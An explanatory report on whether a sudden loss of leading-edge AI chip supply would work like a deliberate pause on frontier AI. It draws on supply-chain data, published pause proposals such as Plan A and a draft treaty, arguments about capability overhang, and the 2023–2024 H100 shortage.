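# Whether a chip supply shock would act as an unplanned pause on frontier AI

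## The argument and the background it needs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and run them on hundreds of thousands of AI accelerators, chips that do the necessary arithmetic far faster than ordinary processors. The best accelerators are leading-edge chips, which are made with the most advanced manufacturing processes. Nearly all of them come from one company, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, so a war, a blockade or the loss of an essential input could cut off much of the supply with little warning. A chip supply shock is a sudden, unplanned loss of a large part of the output of leading-edge AI chips, or of the inputs used to make them.

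Meanwhile, some researchers and campaigners want companies or governments to pause frontier AI so that work on safety can catch up. If frontier AI depends on a fast-growing supply of chips, losing that supply might accidentally have the same effect as an agreed pause. To judge whether it would, readers need to know where accelerators come from, how many are already in use, and what advocates of a pause are asking for.

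### From design to data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design accelerators, but most of them rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make the chips. TSMC's factories, or fabs, build up the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon, then cut the discs into pieces called logic dies. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona and investing in Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are still in Taiwan. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research institute Epoch AI, nearly all of the world's AI chips pass through TSMC. The main exception is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under US export controls and relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Nvidia's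 designs made up about half of all units sold by the end of that year, and over 66% of the computing capacity in use.

The logic die needs nearby memory that supplies data fast enough to keep it working. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips and is made almost entirely by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, HBM accounts for 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. It was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. The memory makers ship HBM to TSMC, which joins it to the logic die in a single package. This step, called advanced packaging, needs its own equipment, and its capacity can run short even when logic dies and HBM are available.

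Manufacturers then mount the accelerators in servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists two common configurations, Nvidia's DGX H100, which holds eight accelerators, and its newer racks of 72. The servers go into data centres that supply power, cooling and networking. One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the data centre around it roughly doubles that. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. The chips' own components are cheap by comparison. Epoch AI estimates that four large designers together spent roughly $53 billion on them in 2025. But output grows only as fast as the slowest step in the chain, so money cannot make up for missing parts. Stockpiled HBM, for example, is useless without logic dies to attach it to.

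### Output and installed base

A supply shock reduces chip output, the flow of new accelerators delivered in a month or a year. It does not switch off the installed base, the stock of accelerators already working in data centres.

AI chips differ in performance, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales through the end of 2025 at around 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take six. If all deliveries had stopped at the end of 2025, the amount in use would therefore still have grown by between a quarter and two-thirds as operators installed chips that had already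 been sold.

The AI computing capacity added each quarter is large compared with the capacity already installed. Epoch AI finds that these quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more computing capacity than OpenAI's entire fleet had nine months earlier.

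People can look at the same figures and expect very different things from a cutoff, depending on whether they compare the stock of AI compute with its trend or with its current size. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it, by computing power, was less than a year old when the year ended. Suppose the stock would have kept tripling each year, but output instead falls to zero. After *t* years the stock would be 1/3^*t* of its trend, or a third after one year and a ninth after two. In absolute terms, it would hardly have shrunk, because accelerators last for several years (how many is disputed). A leading design has typically served in frontier training for 3.9 years after its release. Designs usually leave frontier training because something better arrives, which would not happen in a cutoff.

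Location and ownership matter too, because they determine who could use the stock. Since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The frontier developers had access to much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the total if 16 million were running then, or about half if only 12 million were. The rest serves other AI companies, cloud customers, and systems such as those that rank social media feeds.

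Developers divide their compute between inference, which is running finished models for customers, and R&D, which covers experiments, automated research and final training runs. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D more than half the year before. Anthropic leans further towards R&D. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the company's share-listing documents that serving customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took about two-thirds or more.

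Final training runs get most of the attention but use the smaller share of R&D compute. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Epoch AI finds that most of it went to work other than the final training runs of released models. The same is true of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Automated research is a newer use of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. A compute shortage would therefore constrain both the search for new methods and the size of the next model.

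### What a deliberate pause contains

In a deliberate pause, a company, a group of companies or a government chooses to stop or slow AI development. The pause has a scope, which sets what must stop and what may continue, and it needs verification so that those who comply can tell whether the others do. It also has an aim for the time gained, such as finding better ways to test or control models. Finally, it has conditions for ending. These deserve more thought than they usually get, because unused capacity to raise capabilities, called an overhang, can build up while developers hold back.

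*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* proposes a demanding version of a pause. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, the online supplement to the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The pause would cover the making of new AI chips, the use of existing ones and research on better algorithms, with the aim of preventing machine superintelligence for decades. Verification would rely on the size of the data centres. Training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips, and a data centre that large draws as much power as a small city and shows up on satellite images, so inspectors could find it and visit. The site offers these measures as a first draft and asks for criticism. A pause could be far narrower and still have all five parts.

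A chip supply shock has at most one of the features of a planned pause, which is a partial scope. New chips stop arriving, but existing chips stay in use and research on algorithms stays legal. Nobody decides on the shock, there are no inspectors and no plan for using the time, and it ends when the fabs recover, whether or not anyone is ready. So anyone who claims that a shock would act as a pause must mean that it would have the same effects, and must show how a shortage of chips would cause them.

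### The argument in five premises

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier progress needs growing compute.
2. Growing compute needs new leading-edge chips.
3. A supply shock could stop those chips for long enough to matter.
4. Slower growth in compute means slower growth in capability.
5. That slowdown delivers what people want from a pause.

A long record supports premise 1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used for the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) attributes much of the progress in AI so far to this scaling. That leaves room for other causes, and the record alone doesn't show what would have happened without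 the growth.

Premise 2 depends on where the growth in training compute came from. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an estimate that 40% came from using more chips, about 27% from better chips and about 33% from longer training runs. So about two-thirds of the growth depended on fabs making more or better chips. Training runs can only get so much longer, because a run that lasted for years would produce a model that was out of date by the time it was finished.

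The case for premise 3 rests on the concentration described above and the time it takes to build an alternative. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years and a new leading-edge fab four to five. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a conflict over Taiwan would almost certainly slow AI by disrupting access to compute, and it cites recovery estimates from 20 months to perhaps 15 years. The conflict could be unrelated to AI, but an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that Beijing could look for ways to slow American progress if it came to believe that a breakthrough was near. A shock does not require a war, as the helium and chip shortages of 2026 show. How long a shock must last to be "long enough" depends on the growth it interrupts. At the pace of 2025, losing one year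 would leave the world with a third of the compute it would otherwise have had.

Premise 4, which concerns how capability responds, has thinner support. Epoch AI has argued that compute growth will slow even without a shock, because every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. By that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend implies. In the same analysis, Epoch AI expects AI progress to slow as a result, because developers with less compute run fewer or smaller experiments and so find fewer improvements to their algorithms. The mechanism is plausible, but the forecast slowdown has not yet tested it. Up to October 2026, growth in new computing capacity showed some signs of easing, but none were statistically significant.

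The first four premises, if true, establish only that a shock would slow AI down. Premise 5 has to show that the slowdown would amount to something like a pause. The best case for it is that a shortage avoids the hardest part of an agreement, which is that each developer has reason to fear its rivals will carry on. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's listing documents that it will slow down only together with the industry. A cutoff at TSMC would hold back every company that buys from it at the same time, and none of them could cheat by ordering more chips, because there would be none to buy. Safety researchers would get more time without a negotiated agreement, but they might not be able to use it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is confident about the slowdown but expects little room for safety research if governments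 come to treat AI as a matter of national security during a war.

The first of the three main counterarguments, against premise 1, is that chips already installed keep working after deliveries stop, and that developers can go on researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute. The second, against premise 4, is that algorithmic progress (improvements in method that let the same compute produce a more capable model) could keep capability rising quickly while the number of chips stays fixed. The third, against premise 2, is reallocation: frontier developers could increase their R&D compute without new chips, by moving accelerators from serving customers to R&D or by outbidding the other users who hold more than half of the world's supply.

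## Two kinds of deliberate pause: capping training and halting chip production

A government can slow frontier AI through hardware by restricting how developers use their chips or how many chips they get. A training cap limits the computing used in any one training run, whether or not chip production continues. A production halt stops the manufacture of new AI chips but leaves existing ones in use. A supply shock is an unplanned production halt. The best-known objection to pausing, that progress would leap forward as soon as the pause ended, applies mainly to training caps. Published plans for a pause combine caps and halts in different proportions.

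### Plan A: hold back algorithms, keep building chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks the United States and China should do, not a forecast. In the scenario, a deal between the two countries delays superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at every intellectual task) from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

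Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal would start with chips. The two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. They would trace chips already sold by checking power use and customer records, which the group estimates would find 98.5% of them. All the chips, old and new, would go into licensed data centres, which both countries could monitor with technology that Alexander thinks would take a year or two to get ready.

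Chip production and training both continue, but the two governments cap AI capability and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most gifted humans and spend several years having huge numbers of AIs at that level work out how to make their successors safe. Companies may also research new algorithms, but they must publish what they find, and a body called the Consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use. Most of the improvement is meant to come from bigger training runs, because a very large model that reasons in readable text is probably easier to supervise than a smaller one whose reasoning nobody can read.

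Alexander gives several reasons for not holding everything still. Arms-control deals tend to collapse. Russia suspended New START, its last nuclear treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A country could also hide the missing 1.5% of chips and train a military AI on them, although the group calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage that way. (At the end of 2025, 1.5% of all the AI chips ever sold would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents, half of what SpaceXAI had.) And as chips and algorithms improve, smaller and smaller computers could train a dangerous model, until inspectors could no longer find them all.

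### A treaty that caps training and research

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, have drafted a stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on both training and research, again with the United States and China in the lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and let anyone carry out smaller ones. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

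An H100 running at half its peak 8-bit rate performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore break the ban only very slowly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the upper threshold in under three hours.

Better algorithms could raise capability without larger training runs, so the agreement also bans research that contributes to frontier AI. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. But people could keep using existing models, and fabs could keep making chips as long as the coalition knew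 where each chip went. The restrictions would stay until it was safe to lift them. One suggested test, which might take decades to meet, is a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### Stopping the chips themselves

A third plan, also from the institute, is a chip production moratorium, which would stop the making of new AI chips worldwide but leave training alone. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outline it in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Its main attraction is that rivals could check on each other easily. They would only have to find out whether a few dozen advanced fabs were running, which satellite images and electricity use can reveal, rather than what a data centre was computing. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for verifying a fab shutdown as ready,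 whereas some methods of monitoring how people use chips have no working prototype. As a last resort, one country might impose the moratorium without the others' consent.

They describe limits on existing chips and on algorithm research as helpful additions that may not be necessary "to delay dangerous AI by decades". This is the best support in these plans for the idea that a supply shock would act as a pause, because a shock would also stop chip production while leaving existing chips and algorithm research running. But they hardly argue for it. They say that the effect depends on how soon governments act, and when they wrote in mid-2025 they expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold in two years. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one participant similarly guesses, also without a calculation, that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute would in many cases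 cause a delay of 15 to 30 years even if algorithm research continued.

A proposal from April 2026 goes further and would dismantle the compute supply chain. Governments would close the most advanced fabs and the companies that equip them, including ASML and the German lens maker Zeiss, and compensate the owners. They would also get rid of existing AI chips, paying a premium to anyone who handed in chips the authorities had missed. To stop the industry from re-forming in secret, they might have to monitor its former workers. The case for acting soon is that chipmaking skills spread and chips accumulate, so each year of delay makes it more likely that enough of them will escape government control to undermine the shutdown.

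But hidden chips would matter more in such a world. A secret project with 100,000 GPUs would give a country little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has vast data centres, but it might be decisive if everyone else had scrapped theirs. The AI Futures Project still treats a long global shutdown as a serious option that could turn out better than its own plan.

| | Large training runs | Algorithm research | Chip output | Installed base |
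|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Allowed up to a rising ceiling on capability | Allowed but public; the Consortium can ban the use of a method | Continues under joint control | In use at monitored sites |
| Draft agreement | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Banned if it advances frontier AI | Continues, with every chip tracked | In use at monitored sites |
| Production moratorium | Allowed, with limits as an optional extra | Allowed, with limits as an optional extra | Stopped | In use |
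| Dismantling | Impossible without the chips | Not the target | Stopped, and fabs closed | Removed |
| Supply shock | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped or sharply cut until fabs recover | In use |

### How an overhang builds up

If a cap froze the largest training run at its present size while the world's stock of chips kept tripling every year, developers would have 27 times as many chips after three years. Even if all of those chips were serving customers, a developer could move its share to training once the cap ended and start a run 27 times as large as any before it, without ordering more. Training compute would then grow by three years' worth in the time it took to get the run working. Safety researchers would have had three extra years, but only with old models, and would then have very little time to study each new level of capability before the next one appeared.

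A training cap set below what existing data centres can do, like the one in the draft agreement, creates an overhang on its first day. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, counts as overhang any gain in capability that leading developers could make quickly if they had permission.

The size of the jump would depend on whether developers catch up with the old trend or only resume growing at the old rate. AI Impacts expects something in between. If a training run the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have produced a much worse model in 2018, then compute alone does not make up for lost years. Developers learn from each run, so a team would do better on a run of 10^28 FLOP if it had done one of 10^27 the year before. Progress also brings in revenue, investment, staff and better research tools, and a developer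 held back by a cap would have less of each. These effects make a full catch-up less likely.

A sudden jump also requires the cap to end suddenly. A permanent cap that nobody can evade produces no jump, and a cap that rises gradually spreads the growth out. The risk comes from caps that expire on a fixed date, are struck down in court, or lose support when a rival's progress alarms a government. AI Impacts thinks time is most valuable to safety researchers shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, when they have the most relevant models to study. If so, a cap that gains time early on but leads developers to race through that last stage could be worse than no cap.

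### The quarrel over Plan A

Plan A could build up an unusually large overhang, because it lets the number of chips multiply for a decade while restraining the algorithms that run on them. The research organisation Forethought makes this objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Forethought is concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AIs take over AI research and each generation speeds up the work on the next. The explosion could use whatever chips were available, so having more of them would make it faster.

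In Plan A's own supplement, the stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033. That is fivefold a year, faster than the tripling of 2025. From 2034 to 2040 it grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. Three years at 0.7 add 2.1 orders of magnitude, or about 126-fold growth, which Forethought rounds to 100-fold. One more year at 0.7 and six at 0.2 add another 1.9, or about 80-fold, which Forethought also rounds to 100-fold. By 2040 the world would have roughly 10,000 times the compute of 2030.

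The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would run 5² = 25 times as fast as in 2030. In 2040, after four, it would run 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, which Forethought rounds to about 600. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

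The arithmetic is right, but the figure for 2040 is very uncertain. If compute grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year after 2034, the low end of the supplement's range, the speed-up would be a factor of about 240, and at the high end it would be about 1,600. If each tenfold increase in compute made the explosion three times as fast instead of five times, the figures for 2033 and 2040 would be 9 and 81. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, and applying any such rule across four orders of magnitude is a stretch, because at some point the pace would depend on things other than chips, such as experiments that take a fixed time to run. Forethought's conclusion does not depend on the exact number, since even a factor of 81 would shorten a year to less than five days.

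Unused algorithms would also accumulate. The Consortium bans the use of some methods that anyone can read about, so a country that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. As more countries and companies acquired enough compute for an intelligence explosion, each would have more reason to fear that another would start first.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Forethought accepts that for someone who thinks an uncontrolled explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one is hardly worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

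The AI Futures Project knew about the problem, which Forethought's writer had raised in comments on a draft. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi points to the answer in the group's supporting material and to the plan's central deterrent, "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also run only while they received a steady stream of encrypted messages from the other. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy that side's data centres.

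Forethought doubts that either side could detect a violation and act on it within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would here stop a country from enforcing the deal, because whoever destroyed the other's data centres could expect to lose its own. The enforcing country would also have to destroy fabs and robot factories, which by then would make up most of the economy. China would have particular reason to hesitate. In the scenario it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but if both sides lost their data centres and fell back on chips in storage, it would have only a tenth as much. The reply therefore works only if both governments stay convinced, through several changes of leader, that a fast explosion would be worse than these consequences, which is a demanding condition.

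Forethought tentatively prefers the reverse order, banning new chips and fabs first and letting capability rise slowly through better software. Governments could then add chips later if the new software proved hard to control, whereas they would find it very hard to give up data centres they had already built. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that the resulting models might be harder to understand. A supply shock would also restrict new chips, but nobody would be setting the pace of software progress.

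### Looking for overhang in other technologies

If pauses usually led to catch-up growth, the pattern should appear in other technologies. In late 2023, a researcher went through several hundred graphs for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, using a database of 135 entries on cost and production and 21 case studies of technological progress. The researcher looked for steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause, then a rapid return to the old trend because inputs had kept improving during the pause.

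The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped when war broke out in 1939, but engines kept improving, and jet engines became widely available to private buyers after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record for the first time in 1963. The record then rose very rapidly for two years before progress paused again, still short of the old trend. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars. If more had been at stake, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner and avoided the jump.

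Fibre-optic cables fit the expected curve better, but they stalled because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, not because an outside event held them up. Particle accelerators slowed and sped up in a similar way as new designs replaced old ones that had reached their limits. Prohibition was an actual ban, which the United States reversed in 1933 after 13 years of great advances in industry generally. AI Impacts could not find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

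AI Impacts concludes that overhang is possible but should not be the default expectation. Bans tend to outlast their original term or leave rules behind. For instance, scientists halted all recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, then replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later. Investors and skilled people also leave a field that has lost its promise. A ban on a technology also reduces demand for its inputs, so they improve more slowly. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, so developers under a training cap would probably not keep buying enough chips to triple the stock every year. This is a good reason to expect less overhang from an ordinary cap, but it does not apply to Plan A, in which governments expand the stock on purpose.

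Readers suggested a case the search had missed, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the building of battleships. The treaty system ended in 1936. Aircraft had improved a great deal by then, and the United States went on to build a huge fleet based on aircraft carriers. By one set of figures, its navy grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. One reader counted a more than eightfold increase in its carrier strength during the war.

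The researcher at first found something like an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian, but not for the other great powers. A naval-history blogger then pointed out that the tonnage data mixed warships with supply ships and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. The blogger also argued that the carriers were built more because of the war than because the treaties ended, since the United States would have built many ships for any war with Japan. This is a fair objection to treating the navies as proof of overhang, but it is less reassuring about AI, because a war or a similar crisis is one of the likelier ways for an agreement between the United States and China to end. The same event would then both lift the limits and increase spending.

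The lack of clear cases in the search is only weak evidence, because outside events have rarely stopped a valuable technology while its inputs kept improving.

### What could pile up during a supply shock

In the earlier example, developers had 27 times as many chips at the end of a three-year training cap as at the start. Suppose instead that chip deliveries stop for three years while developers train whatever they like. They end with the chips they started with, minus any that have failed, and they have been using them all along. When the fabs restart, compute can grow only as fast as new chips arrive. If output resumes at its old level and grows at its old rate, the stock of compute reaches each level three years later than it would have without the halt. AI Impacts says that overhang "clearly doesn't apply" to policies that raise the cost of compute, and a chip shortage raises that cost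 steeply.

Some unused algorithmic progress could still build up during the shock. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms, but most of those that worked on existing chips would be used immediately, so they would count as progress during the shock. Methods that help only at larger scales than the available chips allow would have to wait for new ones. The first big deliveries would then raise capability by more than the number of chips suggests. How much more is hard to predict, because nobody could confirm which of these methods worked without the chips.

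Builders could also keep working on data centres. At two of the largest American sites, SpaceXAI's Colossus and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, the buildings, power and cooling seem to have taken about nine months, and the computers another two or three. Having a building ready could therefore save most of a year once chips were available. That could matter for very large projects, since Epoch AI expects lead times to lengthen. If the shock affected only logic dies, memory makers could stockpile HBM too. But these reserves would only shorten the time between making the chips and putting them into use.

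New fabs are the most important exception. During a long shortage, higher chip prices and frightened governments would encourage companies to build fabs outside Taiwan. These fabs would open too late to relieve a short shock. But if Taiwan's fabs recovered at about the time the new ones opened, chip output could rise above its old trend. This is the closest thing to an overhang that a supply shock could produce. It would develop over years, and observers could anticipate it from the fab construction.

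Demand would also be stronger than after a ban. AI Impacts attributes the rarity of catch-up growth to lingering regulation, lost enthusiasm and weaker demand for the inputs, and a chip shortage would not directly cause any of these. It would leave no new rules behind. Investors who see customers bidding up the price of scarce accelerators would have no reason to think that AI has lost its promise, although a war that caused a deep recession could still drive them away. After a shock, developers would have far fewer chips than after a training cap of the same length, and would probably be more willing to pay for new ones.

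## The accelerator shortage of 2023 and 2024

Frontier developers have already worked through one long chip shortage. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, demand for Nvidia's H100 rose much faster than Nvidia could deliver it, and at the worst point buyers waited most of a year. If scarce chips slow frontier AI, the effect should be visible in the models of the next two years. Some of the evidence suggests such an effect, but it is hard to interpret. The shortage also differed from a supply shock because chip output kept rising throughout.

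### What ran short

The tightest constraint was packaging. TSMC could make enough logic dies, but it lacked capacity in CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the packaging process used for nearly every major AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC* (September 2023) quotes the company's chairman, Mark Liu, as saying it could support about 80% of its customers' needs and would take a year and a half to catch up. Liu blamed a sudden threefold rise in demand for CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023).

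High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was a lesser problem at first. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that AI chipmakers could initially get more memory by buying a larger share of the industry's existing output. That slack was running out by May 2024, when SK Hynix said it had sold all its HBM for 2024 and nearly all for 2025. Even so, TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, which helps explain why chips are scarce again in 2026.

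Buyers waited 8 to 11 months for finished H100s at the peak and three to four months by February 2024, according to UBS estimates reported in Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. By then, some customers who had bought large quantities were reselling them, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024). TweakTown's *NVIDIA H100 AI GPU lead times improve* put the wait at two to three months by April. The scarcity also showed in Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, which rose from 63% to 76% in the year to January 2024, although cheaper components contributed.

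Spring 2024 is therefore a reasonable date for when H100 supply eased, but not for when the shortage ended. In May 2024 Nvidia told investors that it was still short of supply and expected to remain so into the following year (S&P Global, 2024). Both accounts can be true if customers who could now get an H100 within weeks were also ordering many more chips than before. CNAS finds that power for data centres was the most common limit on new AI computing in 2024 and 2025.

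### A shortage in which supply grew

Nvidia's data-centre revenue gives a rough measure of chip output. The figures below come from the company's *Form 8-K* (2023), its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* and a later Nvidia table. The figure for the April 2023 quarter is the year's total minus the other three quarters.

| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue ($ billion) | Change on previous quarter |
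|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 3.6 | |
| April 2023 | 4.3 | +19% |
| July 2023 | 10.3 | +141% |
| October 2023 | 14.5 | +41% |
| January 2024 | 18.4 | +27% |
| April 2024 | 22.6 | +23% |
| July 2024 | 26.3 | +16% |
| October 2024 | 30.8 | +17% |
| January 2025 | 35.6 | +16% |

Revenue rose fivefold in the first year and nearly doubled in the second. It did not fall in any quarter, and it rose most steeply in the middle of 2023, when buyers were complaining most. The number of chips sold must have grown more slowly than revenue, because Nvidia was earning more on what it sold. Across all its products, Nvidia's cost of revenue (what it spends on making them) still grew fast, rising about 2.4-fold in the year to January 2024, while total revenue rose 3.7-fold.

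The shortfall was also smaller than the long waits suggest. If TSMC really was meeting 80% of demand, output had to grow by 25% to close the gap. That would take about three months if output was growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has since 2024, and less than two months if it was growing fivefold, as Nvidia's revenue did in 2023. The true gap may have been even smaller, because orders overstate demand when customers fear a shortage and order more than they need. CNAS notes that chip buyers double-booked in this way during the pandemic.

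A developer at the back of the queue lost more time than this average. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs normally takes about half a year, so an 11-month wait would have delayed such a buyer by about five extra months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had a commercial interest in encouraging early purchases, told investors in May 2024 that "getting started three months earlier is everything", as quoted in The Stack's *Jensen Huang*. A delay of a few months could well decide which company led without much changing when anyone reached a given capability.

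In a supply shock, by contrast, output would fall. So even if a shortage like the one in 2023 had little effect on the frontier, a real cutoff might not be harmless.

### What a slowdown would look like

If the shortage slowed the frontier, the compute used to train leading models should have grown more slowly than its long-run trend. The gaps between record-setting models should have become longer, and developers should have postponed launches for lack of chips. Once supply eased, compute growth should have sped up for a while and then returned to its old rate.

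These effects would reach new models late, because chips take months to install and a training run takes months more. The shortage did not delay GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, because OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. The worst of the shortage should therefore appear in models released in 2024, and the relief of spring 2024 in models from around the end of that year. Grok 3 fits this timetable. xAI built a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s in 122 days in 2024, trained the model there, and released it in February 2025.

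### Training compute fell behind, then recovered

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes training compute estimates for some well-known models. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25, a growth rate of 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a leading model released in November 2024 would have used about 2.7 × 10^26. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released that month used an estimated 3.8 × 10^25, about a seventh as much, and that is the highest estimate for any 2024 model in the data. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, not far below the 6.9 × 10^26 that the trend implies. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 averaged 4.2-fold a year, so by 2025 the largest training runs had made up most of the shortfall.

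This looks very much like the predicted slowdown and rebound, but the resemblance may be misleading because the estimates are rough. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4, and inferred the figure for GPT-4o from the model's test scores. The data also cover only a selection of models and omit some large ones, such as Google's Gemini Ultra of December 2023.

A more serious difficulty is that developers had other reasons to train smaller models, which are cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, well over a year after H100s became easier to buy, and Epoch AI's best estimate is that it used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4. By then OpenAI had far more chips and could have done a large training run. If it chose a fairly small one anyway, it may have made the same choice in 2024.

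A shortage could also be hidden in the figures. Epoch AI points out that a developer can keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two after its stock of chips stops keeping pace with them, by giving training a larger share of the chips. That would leave fewer for experiments and customers.

### A flat year on the Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's scores on many benchmark tests into a single number. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. No model in Epoch AI's data beat that until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, which scored only 126.6. Five more records followed before the end of 2024, the last being 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December.

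The wait of eleven and a half months was similar to the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the improvement was much smaller. GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor by seven points, while Claude 3 Opus improved on GPT-4 by less than one. METR, a research organisation, found a similar plateau in time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. It measured about five minutes for GPT-4 and between six and seven for Claude 3 Opus and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. One model released in between reached eight and a half.

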